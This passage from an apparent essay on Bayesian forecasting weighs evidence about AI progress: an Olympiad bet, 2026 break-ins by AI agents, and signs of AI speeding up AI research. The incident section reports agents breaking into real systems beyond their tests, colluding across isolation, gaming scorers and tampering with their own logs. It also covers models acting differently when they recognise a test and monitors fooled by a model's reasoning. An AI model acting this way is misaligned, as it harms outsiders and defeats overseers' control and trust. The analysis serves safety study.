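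| Claim | Before | After a gold medal | Likelihood ratio | Implied probability if no AI won gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 2.0 | 23.7% |
| Hard takeoff | 30% | 50% | 2.3 | 28.3% |

The last column follows from the conservation of expected evidence. Since Christiano gave a medal an 8% chance, 25% must equal 0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × 23.7%. He therefore expected four years without a medal to lower his estimate only from 25% to 23.7%.

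He added that his updates would be somewhat smaller if an AI won gold in only some of the years and without solving the hardest problems. That is what happened, so the ratios for the actual result are below 2.0 and 2.3. Christiano had put only 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem, and he felt more confident about this prediction. Solving such problems goes with winning gold among people, but he thought the link was loose for machines, because some years have several problems that a computer can solve by routine methods, and an AI would have four chances at an easy year.

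### Why was it so hard to find a disagreement?

Neither man considered the Olympiad question central. Christiano called it mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. He said it had little bearing on bigger questions, such as whether trends are a good guide to AI progress and whether progress is continuous in areas where many people are working. He thought plenty of other forecasts did bear on those questions, but the two of them couldn't find one they disagreed about.

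Yudkowsky had proposed several events that he thought were more likely in Christiano's picture of the future than in his own, such as programmers of ordinary skill earning $10 million a year, or someone spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model. Christiano replied that he didn't expect many such programmers either, and didn't expect such a training run until after people had faced the main danger from AI. Yudkowsky's third suggestion was that the world economy would double within four years at some point before the world ended. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could win only once a catastrophe looked too close for a four-year doubling to happen first, which would be too late to help a forecaster.

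They also searched for something Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he too could make a surprising prediction, but found no clean disagreement that would be settled in time. Two detailed theories can differ completely about the 2040s and still give nearly the same likelihoods to everything that might happen in the next four years. The sceptics and worried forecasters in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* searched for eight weeks and had the same difficulty. Christiano thought that events rarely falsify a worldview and usually leave it "modestly undermined".

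### Five manageable problems and a brutal one

By the summer of 2025 a medal was much less surprising than it had been in 2021. Google's AlphaProof had solved four of the six problems at the 2024 contest, one short of what gold usually requires. Epoch AI published its interpretation of the possible results before the 2025 contest, along with their probabilities:

| Possible result | Epoch AI's probability | Its interpretation |
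|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof wins gold | 70% | Probably nothing new, since it could grind out long case-by-case proofs |
| AlphaProof solves problems in a creative way | 5% | A new ability |
| A general language model solves three problems | 60% | Gradual progress at writing proofs |
| A language model finds a creative solution, or solves problem 3 or 6 | 5% | At least a leap in writing proofs, and possibly much more |

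The essay warned that medals are an unreliable measure, because the score needed for gold depends on how well the human contestants do, and the problems AI finds hard differ from the ones people find hard. It predicted that people would have to examine the individual solutions to tell whether a result meant anything.

The models from Google and OpenAI then solved the same five problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the result was uninformative because of bad luck with the questions. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates Olympiad problems on a difficulty scale where 50 means "brutal". He rated the five solved problems at 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the one the models missed at 50. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 in a similar US contest, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40. The contest therefore had no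 problems at the difficulty that would have shown whether AI was improving.

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether the new models had become creative at mathematics or only more reliable at what earlier models could do. With invented likelihoods, three kinds of problem compare as follows (weights are in decibans):

| Difficulty | Chance of solving it if only more reliable | Chance if also creative | Weight for creativity if solved | Weight if missed |
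|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 90% | 95% | +0.2 | −3.0 |
| 35 to 40 | 10% | 50% | +7.0 | −2.6 |
| 50 | 1% | 10% | +10.0 | −0.4 |

Solving the problem rated 25 and missing the one rated 50 gives a total of −0.2 decibans, which is almost no evidence. A problem of medium difficulty would have been informative whether it was solved or missed.

One of Epoch AI's 5% events occurred when the models solved problem 3. A forecaster who had recorded "solves problem 3 or 6" as a sign of a leap would have counted this as strong evidence. But problem 3, normally one of the two hardest, was in 2025 one where, as Epoch AI put it, doing the obvious thing works. The essay had used a problem's position as a stand-in for its difficulty, and that year position was a poor guide. Epoch AI has a fair defence against the charge of changing its standard after a good result, because it relied on an outside expert's ratings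 and had earlier warned about medals. Still, the models solved two more problems than Epoch AI had thought most likely, so the result must have been some evidence about the pace of progress.

Epoch AI did see an advance in reliability. With one submission per problem, the models produced five proofs without a logical gap. A computer can't automatically check a proof written in ordinary language, so this was a small sign that training was beginning to work on tasks without automatic grading. Steve Newman's fast and slow paths differ on whether such training works. But mathematicians agree far more about what makes a proof valid than managers do about what makes a plan good.

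### One medal, several questions

The same medal is good evidence on some questions and useless on others:

| Question | What the medal was worth |
|---|---|
| Was Yudkowsky's 2021 forecast better than Christiano's? | A ratio of 2 in Yudkowsky's favour |
| Will transformative AI arrive by 2040? | A ratio of a little under 2 for yes, on Christiano's 2022 estimates |
| Could the new models solve problems that need creativity? | Almost nothing |
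| Could they write rigorous proofs reliably at the first attempt? | Good evidence that they could |
| Are past trends a good guide to AI progress? | Almost nothing, since Christiano saw hardly any trend in theorem proving to extrapolate |

The answers also depend on the date from which the forecaster updates. Christiano's ratio of 2 applies to someone who knows what he knew in 2022 and then learns that an AI won a medal by 2025. Someone who had followed AI mathematics until July 2025 already knew about most of the progress, so the medal itself had a smaller ratio for them. If they gave an AI gold medal a 70% chance just before the contest, the medal could multiply the probability of any scenario by at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4. Applying Christiano's full update on the day of the announcement would count the earlier progress twice.

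AI mathematics has since moved from school contests to a Millennium Prize problem and hundreds of other open problems. This is consistent with Epoch AI's verdict that "we didn't learn much", which was not evidence that progress was slow. Epoch AI had written that the new models might well have new abilities that this set of problems couldn't reveal.

### Agents that broke into real systems

In the largest of the 2026 incidents, agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied it from inside OpenAI for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

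Anthropic's Claude models also gained access to real systems in four incidents. In a separate case, Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in 9 of 43 runs.

The number of incidents is stronger evidence than the headline that an AI attacked a real person. Suppose one forecaster thinks a model like this strays outside a test in 2% of runs and another thinks 20%. The chance of at least one incident in 43 runs is 58% on the first view and almost 100% on the second, so someone who reads only the headline has a likelihood ratio of just 1.7 in favour of the 20% rate. Nine incidents in 43 runs favour that rate by about a million to one, if the runs are independent.

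A high rate doesn't explain why the models did it. Investigators considered several accounts, and three of them cover most of the public argument:

- **Honest mistake.** The model takes real systems for part of a simulated exercise, and would stop if it knew the truth.
- **Recklessness.** The model pursues the task it was given and carries on even if outsiders may get hurt.
- **Hidden hostile aims.** The model wants something other than what its developers intended, and uses the task as cover.

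The break-ins were fairly likely under each of these three accounts. The testers had asked the models to hack into computers and had switched off the usual safeguards. In Anthropic's four incidents, they had also told the models that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. A mistaken or reckless model would treat whatever it could reach as a target. Hostile aims might make a break-in somewhat less likely, because a patient model would have reason to wait until nobody was recording it. The break-ins were strong evidence only against a fourth account, in which models check what they have permission to do and stay within it.

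The models' statements about themselves were not much better evidence. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the incidents on 30 July, soon after the company found them. At the time, Anthropic thought they were closer to operational failures, because Claude kept referring to the internet as a simulation in its reasoning. In September Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and said it should not have made such strong claims from the model's own words. An honestly mistaken model would say it was in a simulation, but so would a reckless model making excuses, and so might a hostile one that expected people to read its reasoning.

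### Which findings separated the accounts?

To get further, investigators needed a finding that would be likely under one account and unlikely under another. Anthropic got one by changing the information Mythos 5 had. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the evidence from its incident, one piece at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence as real in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions. Evidently, the model could tell that evidence came from real systems but interpreted it differently when it had a task to finish.

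The researchers then replayed the incident from shortly before a harmful decision and added further signs that the internet was real. In one set of replays, these signs raised the share in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time regardless. This is hard to explain as an honest mistake, since a mistaken model should become more careful as it learns the truth. However, when the researchers inserted an explicit statement that a system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 dropped its original plan in every replay, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of which systems it could touch made it stop 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, and 40% if it came three turns earlier.

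These findings fit together as follows. The likelihoods are invented, and each one assumes the rows above it:

| Reading | Honest mistake | Recklessness | Hidden hostile aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model breaks into a real system during a test | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Its reasoning calls the system simulated | 95% | 70% | 70% |
| It carries on when the signs of reality are hard to ignore | 10% | 70% | 70% |
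| It drops the plan when told flatly that the system is real | 95% | 50% | 30% |
| Investigators find no concealment and no wider aims | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| All five | 5% | 14% | 3% |

After two rows, an honest mistake is slightly ahead, which was Anthropic's position in July. The third row reverses this, and by the end recklessness is favored over an honest mistake by 2.7 to 1. The two accounts overlap more than the separate columns suggest, because a model can reason its way to a belief that is sincere but convenient. Anthropic's conclusion combines recklessness with what it calls biased reasoning.

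Recklessness leads hostile aims by nearly 5 to 1, but much of that lead depends on how good the search for concealment was. Suppose a hostile model would hide something in 60% of cases. A search that catches four in five of these would find nothing 52% of the time, close to the figure in the table. A search that catches one in five would find nothing 88% of the time, so finding nothing would be almost no evidence against hostile aims. Anthropic reported that some of its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Its interpretability tools, which look at a model's internal activity, gave weak hints that Mythos 5 was less sure than it sounded, but those tools can also produce false results.

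In October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reported replays of AISI's own case. Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unconnected person. The technical report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, adds that the model frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. This counts heavily against an honest mistake, and more clearly than Anthropic's replays did. It does little to distinguish recklessness from hostile aims, since both predict a model that knows about the harm and goes ahead. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies.

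Other Claude models behaved differently, so it would be wrong to treat the incidents as repeated readings of one indicator. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise covered it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often, as we would expect if it had made an honest mistake about permission. An internal research model had stopped when it recognised a real company's name, but when researchers replayed that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, which made the original stop less reassuring. But when they gave the same model a way to abandon a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding that its original target had gone, which a model with hostile aims would have had less reason to do.

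### Whom were the agents trying to fool?

An honest mistake can't explain the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often said in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and found none that concluded the attack was allowed. Some agents raised ethical objections, but the objections rarely changed what they did.

That leaves recklessness and hostile aims, which the agents' motives help tell apart. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they tried to get a passing score anyway. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. In 97 cases the agent was looking for information about the program that would score it, or access to it, and in 89 it was looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. These priorities would be unusual for an agent with hostile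 aims.

The agents tried to hide things, and at least 20% of those in the dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the purpose was always to deceive the automated scorer. Reasoning about how to avoid detection by people was rare and weak. An agent obsessed with its score has a strong reason to fool the scorer and little reason to fool anyone else, whereas an agent with hostile aims would worry most about the people who could shut it down. If concealment of some kind had a 60% chance under both accounts, discovering it would not help tell them apart, though many people would take it as a sign of hostile aims. Discovering that almost all of the concealment was aimed at the scorer might favour recklessness by a factor of three or four.

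Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts and six days on site, so they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that same model. The investigators caught it making errors, suspected it of being too charitable to the agents, and could not rule out that it had lied. The finding that agents rarely plotted against people is less convincing because the model that did most of the reading may have been protecting them. The finding also depends on the agents' own account of their reasoning, which may not be truthful, although they seem to have written it with little thought for human readers.

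One finding fits none of the three accounts well. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others, and 21 of the 100 agents in the sample mentioned helping their peers or the group. Recklessness about their own tasks wouldn't lead us to expect agents to risk those tasks for others. An OpenAI researcher gave the mundane explanation that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, but the investigators had no mandate to check this.

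### What if the model thinks it is being tested?

All the replays were simulations, and models increasingly detect when they are in one. This makes good and bad behaviour in a test harder to interpret.

Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran newer models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models took harmful action only after saying, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why newer models do better. Better training would be good news, but if the models are only better at recognising tests, their improvement may not carry over to real work.

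Imagine a careful model, which attacks in only 5% of the runs it takes for real, and a reckless one, which attacks in 60% of them. Awareness of testing can spoil the comparison in two ways. The careful model may attack freely in a test because it thinks nobody can get hurt, or the reckless model may behave well in a test because it thinks somebody is watching. The table treats each possibility separately. It assumes that the careful model attacks in 60% of recognised tests in the one case, and that the reckless model attacks in only 5% of them in the other:

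| Share of tests the model recognises | Ratio for recklessness after an attack, if careful models treat tests as harmless | Ratio for carefulness after good behaviour, if reckless models behave well in tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At 90% recognition, neither result is worth recording. UK AISI faces the same problem with its tests of whether models would sabotage safety research. It found no unprompted sabotage in any model it tested, but lists models' growing awareness of evaluation as one reason for caution.

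Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. They argue that the model's reasons for this claim were often invalid, so the claim may be an excuse it would also use outside a test. This argument is persuasive for Mythos 5, which made the same claim on the real internet, but weaker for a model that says it is in a simulation only when it is.

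Comparisons between versions of the same test are more reliable than single scores. If a model is equally suspicious in two replays but attacks less when nobody has authorised the attack, its suspicion can't explain the difference. Anthropic says it has most confidence in these comparisons, partly because errors in its automated grading tend to affect both versions alike.

How useful this evidence is depends on what the forecaster wants to know. The break-ins were little help in estimating the chance that AI systems have hostile aims, and the follow-up work helped a moderate amount. But the break-ins alone helped a great deal in estimating how often AI agents will damage outsiders by accident, because a model that mistakes the real world for a simulation does the same damage as one that doesn't.

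## Which readings would show that AI is speeding up its own development?

Months before the break-ins, Anthropic's Mythos models had started a different argument. The company announced the first of them in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and by its own index of benchmark scores the new model was worth about six months of progress. AI companies want AI to automate AI research and so speed up its own improvement. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, asked whether that had begun, and listed four explanations for a model so far ahead of trend:

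- Chance. One model can land above the trend by luck, or because its maker had fallen behind and was catching up.
- A large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. Anthropic could not keep increasing its training runs at that rate, so progress would soon return to the old pace.
- New agent skills. Models may have learned to plan and correct errors in a general way, so that each gain makes much longer tasks possible.
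- AI-driven research. AI may have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were progressing three times as fast.

Todd found chance and a large training run the most plausible explanations but could not rule out the others. Several causes can operate together, so it is easiest to treat each explanation as a claim about the main cause.

### The readings of spring and summer

The jump on Anthropic's index can't count as evidence for any of the four explanations, because each was put forward to explain it. Mythos's standing against other companies' models can count. When outsiders converted its score to the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Mythos was roughly on the industry's trend. A reader of the essay pointed out that this was the same Anthropic data in another form, so it doesn't independently confirm the size of the jump. The comparison does show that Anthropic had been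 behind, which favours the explanation that it was catching up.

Todd's favourite single benchmark was METR's time horizon. He expected about 6 hours for Mythos at 80% success, but METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes. That is still about three times the 1 hour he gives for Opus 4.6. Horizons that double every three and a half months take nearly six months to triple, so Mythos was ahead of trend, but by much less than he expected. The shortfall counts most against new agent skills as an explanation, since those skills should improve results on METR's longer tasks. Another reader also doubted that explanation, because junior programmers who can finish a task of several weeks can't necessarily run a project of several years.

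Revenue was also growing faster. The combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But combined growth can accelerate even when no single company's growth does, because the faster-growing company becomes a larger share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If two companies grow 3.5-fold and tenfold, their combined revenue grows 5.1-fold when the faster one starts the year with a quarter of it, and 8.4-fold when it starts with three quarters. Anthropic's own growth did accelerate, with revenue tripling in the first three months of 2026, but customers pay for useful models regardless of what made them useful, so faster revenue growth is about equally probable under all four explanations.

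Compute prices have the same weakness. The cost of renting AI chips used to fall about 30% a year, but it rose 30% in the four months before Todd wrote. He estimates that an H100 chip, which rents for about $2 an hour, can run about ten AI workers as able as GPT-5. If AI could do everything a remote worker does, the price might rise towards a white-collar wage of $50 an hour. We would expect a rise if algorithms were improving faster than the supply of chips was growing, but also if many programmers had just started using coding agents.

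Researchers' own reports bear more directly on the question. In February, the median Anthropic researcher surveyed thought Opus 4.6 doubled their productivity. For Mythos, the average estimate was fourfold, and one of 18 respondents thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher. But METR has found that programmers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them, and in May METR (2026) criticised a similar Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated the true gain from Mythos at about 1.6-fold. Todd reckons this would speed up overall progress only 1.2-fold, because research also needs computing power.

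Timing is the best evidence against AI-driven research. Mythos could not have sped up the work that produced it, so the relevant figure is the twofold gain from Opus 4.6. If labour and computing power matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, and tripling the pace would take at least a ninefold gain in labour, far more than even the researchers' own estimate.

In August, a study by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush in METR's *Notes* looked for the effects of AI outside the companies, using public records to see whether language models had sped up discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Mathematics is the clearest case so far, since AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October. But faster discovery in mathematics or security would show that models had become good at those subjects, which is likely under any of the explanations. Only algorithms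 are close to AI research, and the public record of them is a poor guide because companies keep their best methods secret. METR (2026) also warns that agents may solve textbook versions of training problems without being able to improve the highly optimised methods that leading companies use. If public discoveries of algorithms had a 50% chance of speeding up with AI-driven research and a 35% chance without it, seeing them speed up would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4.

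The table turns these arguments into rough likelihoods. They are illustrative guesses, and each one assumes the readings above it.

| Reading | Chance or catching up | Large training run | New agent skills | AI-driven research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos is on the industry's trend on Epoch's scale | 70% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Its time horizon is ahead of trend but well short of 6 hours | 50% | 50% | 30% | 40% |
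| Revenue growth rises to an annual rate of 8-fold | 60% | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Researchers report only a twofold gain from Opus 4.6 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 15% |
| Compute prices rise 30% in four months | 40% | 45% | 50% | 50% |
| Discoveries in mathematics speed up | 50% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Probability after all six, from an even start | 41% | 26% | 25% | 8% |

The result is close to Todd's own view. Almost all of the evidence against AI-driven research comes from one row, the researchers' reports. Without it, the final probability would be 26%, about where it started. Revenue, compute prices and mathematics, which made most of the news, hardly change the result.

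### From one model to a year of them

During its eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR found that the company's index had risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A single model that scored well by chance could not produce this increase. However, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

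If a large training run caused the rise, we would expect a step up at Mythos, then a return to the old slope. Anthropic's public models fit that pattern reasonably well, but Mowshowitz points out that its unreleased models kept to the faster slope after Mythos. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos also fits well if the slope afterwards is 1.63 times as steep as before. So a large run may explain part of the rise but probably not all of it. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

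A version of the agent-skills explanation has held up better. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn to work through problems step by step by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic's models showed a similar speed-up only in late 2025. If AI-driven research had caused a second acceleration, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as they did before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once. Anthropic may simply have got the benefits of reasoning training a year later.

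Industry-wide measures show no new acceleration. Epoch AI's scale gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026. Scores therefore rose 20 points in 14 months and then 16 points in 13 months, though two intervals make only a crude trend. The doubling time for time horizons also barely changed during 2026. *METR Time Horizons* put it at about 3.5 months at the start of the year, and Kinniment and colleagues put it at 3.6 months in November. If AI were greatly speeding up research across the industry, doubling times should have begun to shrink. However, these figures are for public models, and the newest tasks are hard to compare with the old ones.

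The best argument against AI-driven research has weakened. By the autumn, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a twelvefold gain from internal models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that the gain would have to be about tenfold if AI had doubled the pace of progress. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as methods, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. Better methods require experiments as well as labour, so under the square-root rule researchers would have to be four to nine times as productive. Cotra's estimate is higher because good ideas get harder to find as people use them up.

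Cotra finds the match with the staff's twelvefold figure surprisingly good, but it is weaker support than it looks because self-reports may be as inflated as before. If Greenblatt was right to cut fourfold to 1.6-fold, the same discount would cut twelvefold to about fivefold. That is near the bottom of the range Cotra gets before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, but it could still account for much of the acceleration, unlike February's twofold figure.

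Records of finished work are less subjective than surveys, but hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. METR's Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this makes each researcher more than twice as productive, but others at METR disagree. One reader described producing code for many more ideas without finding good ones any more often, in which case extra code is weak evidence of extra progress.

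### Why the fall in pretraining loss was informative

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict a huge quantity of text, and it later learns particular skills through reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. For each small piece of text, the model assigns a probability to what actually comes next, and the loss is the average of minus the logarithm of that probability, so a lower loss is better. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) gives OpenAI's record of this measure, which he hopes companies will use in shared safety standards. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, that model gave the actual next piece of text about 16% more probability on average than GPT-4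 did.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The improvement from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate but takes less than one at the new rate.

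Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. They describe loss as a fixed minimum plus a part that shrinks with compute:

loss = minimum + A / (compute)^α

Here A and α are positive constants. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the second part shrinks by a constant percentage, so loss falls by less each year. For example, if the second part starts at an invented value of 0.30 and shrinks by 10% a year, loss falls by 0.030, then 0.027, then 0.024. A faster fall would require some other change, such as faster growth in compute, better data or better methods.

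Almost every explanation predicts that loss will keep falling, so a fall alone has a likelihood ratio near 1. A fall seven times as fast might have a 2% chance if nothing important about pretraining had changed and a 40% chance if something had. That would be a ratio of 20, or 13 decibans, in favor of a change, though it would not identify the change.

Loss also leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, which makes it a poor measure of a finished model but useful for testing the agent-skills explanation. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss although their capability scores were 127 and 149. If late reasoning training fully explained the faster progress of 2026, loss should have stayed on its old trend.

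### Which explanations survive the loss data?

A measurement error might account for some of the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, that OpenAI admits its test set is small, and that the company may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into pieces. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and made the old trend look too flat. This error would not explain the steep fall of 2026, when OpenAI was presumably no longer switching methods. The test set also consists of OpenAI's own code, so training on more code would make this loss fall faster than the loss on ordinary prose.

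A more serious rival explanation, which requires no help from AI, is a backlog of human ideas. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and METR's graph bends at the same time. OpenAI could then have used the computing power it had accumulated for several larger runs in quick succession.

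The scaling law supports gw's account of the stall. If the minimum is fixed, loss can fall seven times as fast only if the logarithm of effective compute, which counts better methods as extra compute, grows at least seven times as fast. If OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining was quadrupling every year before 2026, it would now have to grow about 16,000-fold a year. If it was growing only 1.5-fold a year, the new rate would be about 17-fold, which is far more plausible. So the slowness of the old trend probably explains much of the factor of seven. Mowshowitz makes the related observation that loss barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

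Better data could also lower loss without a larger training run. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with methods and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 12, and better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their models were tiny by commercial standards. The finding fits both remaining accounts, since either people or AI systems could have improved the data.

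In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded to Pachocki with the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and outside estimates have typically been too high. This weakens the inference from Mythos's price that its training run was exceptionally large, although Kaplan doesn't say that Mythos itself took fewer than 10^26 operations. It also doesn't show whether the algorithmic progress came from human ideas or AI-driven research.

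It is also not always clear whether progress comes from more compute or from new ideas. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in small training runs and 4-fold in large ones. When a company trains a larger model, the extra gain from such a technique can look like new algorithmic progress even though the idea is old.

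### A backlog of ideas or help from AI?

By the end of 2026 the question is no longer why one model was ahead of trend, but what is mainly responsible for the current pace. The twofold gain that researchers reported in February says little about that, so the forecaster has to start again. METR draws a similar distinction, and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 than they do now. Here are the four candidates that remain, again with invented likelihoods that assume the rows above:

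| Reading | Larger runs | Late reasoning training | Backlog of human ideas | AI-driven research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's unreleased models stay on the faster slope | 25% | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| Time horizons and Epoch's index keep their earlier pace | 50% | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| OpenAI's loss falls seven times as fast | 30% | 10% | 40% | 30% |
| Kaplan credits algorithms more than training compute | 15% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
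| Probability after all four, from an even start | 7% | 12% | 43% | 39% |

The backlog gets only 30% in the first row because gw's story is about OpenAI, and nobody has described a similar stall at Anthropic. It gets a higher percentage than AI-driven research in the third row because OpenAI must have developed the models it released in early 2026 largely in 2025, when AI gave researchers less help.

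Forecasters could reasonably dispute the 40%. gw, who calls the backlog "the null hypothesis to beat", would probably put it higher. Someone who doubts that two years of unused ideas could go on producing gains for most of a year would put it lower. Halving or doubling it changes which explanation leads:

| Chance of the loss reading with a backlog | Backlog of human ideas | AI-driven research |
|---|---|---|
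| 20% | 27% | 49% |
| 40% | 43% | 39% |
| 80% | 60% | 27% |

The public evidence supports saying only that AI-driven research is a leading candidate for the main cause. METR goes further and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons, so outsiders have to treat the conclusion as testimony. If METR had a 70% chance of reaching it when AI-driven research was the main cause and a 25% chance otherwise, the probability that AI-driven research is the main cause would rise from 39% to 64%. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they saw one because they were looking for it. But METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

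Anthropic has also told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest earlier pace, plausibly because of AI. Companies list many risks in documents for investors, so this statement adds little evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more informative, because it finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by July.

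The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, changed its forecasts five days after METR's assessment appeared. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. They now also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is speeding up one laboratory's research, so a forecaster who has already counted METR's assessment should adjust little further for this update. The update does show how much such an estimate moved people who study the question closely.

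The next reading to look for is how much compute OpenAI needs to train a model to a fixed loss, such as 0.76. If OpenAI is working through a backlog, the compute required should fall sharply until the backlog runs out, then return to its slower historical decline. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the fast decline should continue. OpenAI's lowest loss would be a worse indicator, because larger runs also lower it. Pachocki has also proposed that companies agree not to pass certain levels of loss until they can monitor their models better. Under such an agreement, we could infer nothing about research from a loss that stopped falling. Companies could still measure the compute needed to reach a level they had already passed. Davidson guesses that they measure algorithmic progress every few months anyway, and calls on them to publish such data.

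Suppose the required compute has a 60% chance of falling as fast in 2027 as in 2026 if AI is driving research, and a 20% chance if the recent gains came from a backlog. On the public evidence, the odds of AI-driven research against a backlog are now about 0.9 to 1. Another year of equally fast decline would raise them to 2.7 to 1, and a slowdown would make them about 2.2 to 1 in favour of the backlog.

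## Do people who use explicit likelihood ratios judge better?

The odds on what is driving AI progress came from multiplying likelihoods that a forecaster had to judge. An experienced forecaster might do just as well by reading the same evidence and forming an opinion. Psychologists began testing this in the 1960s, and intelligence agencies soon took an interest.

### What people did with poker chips

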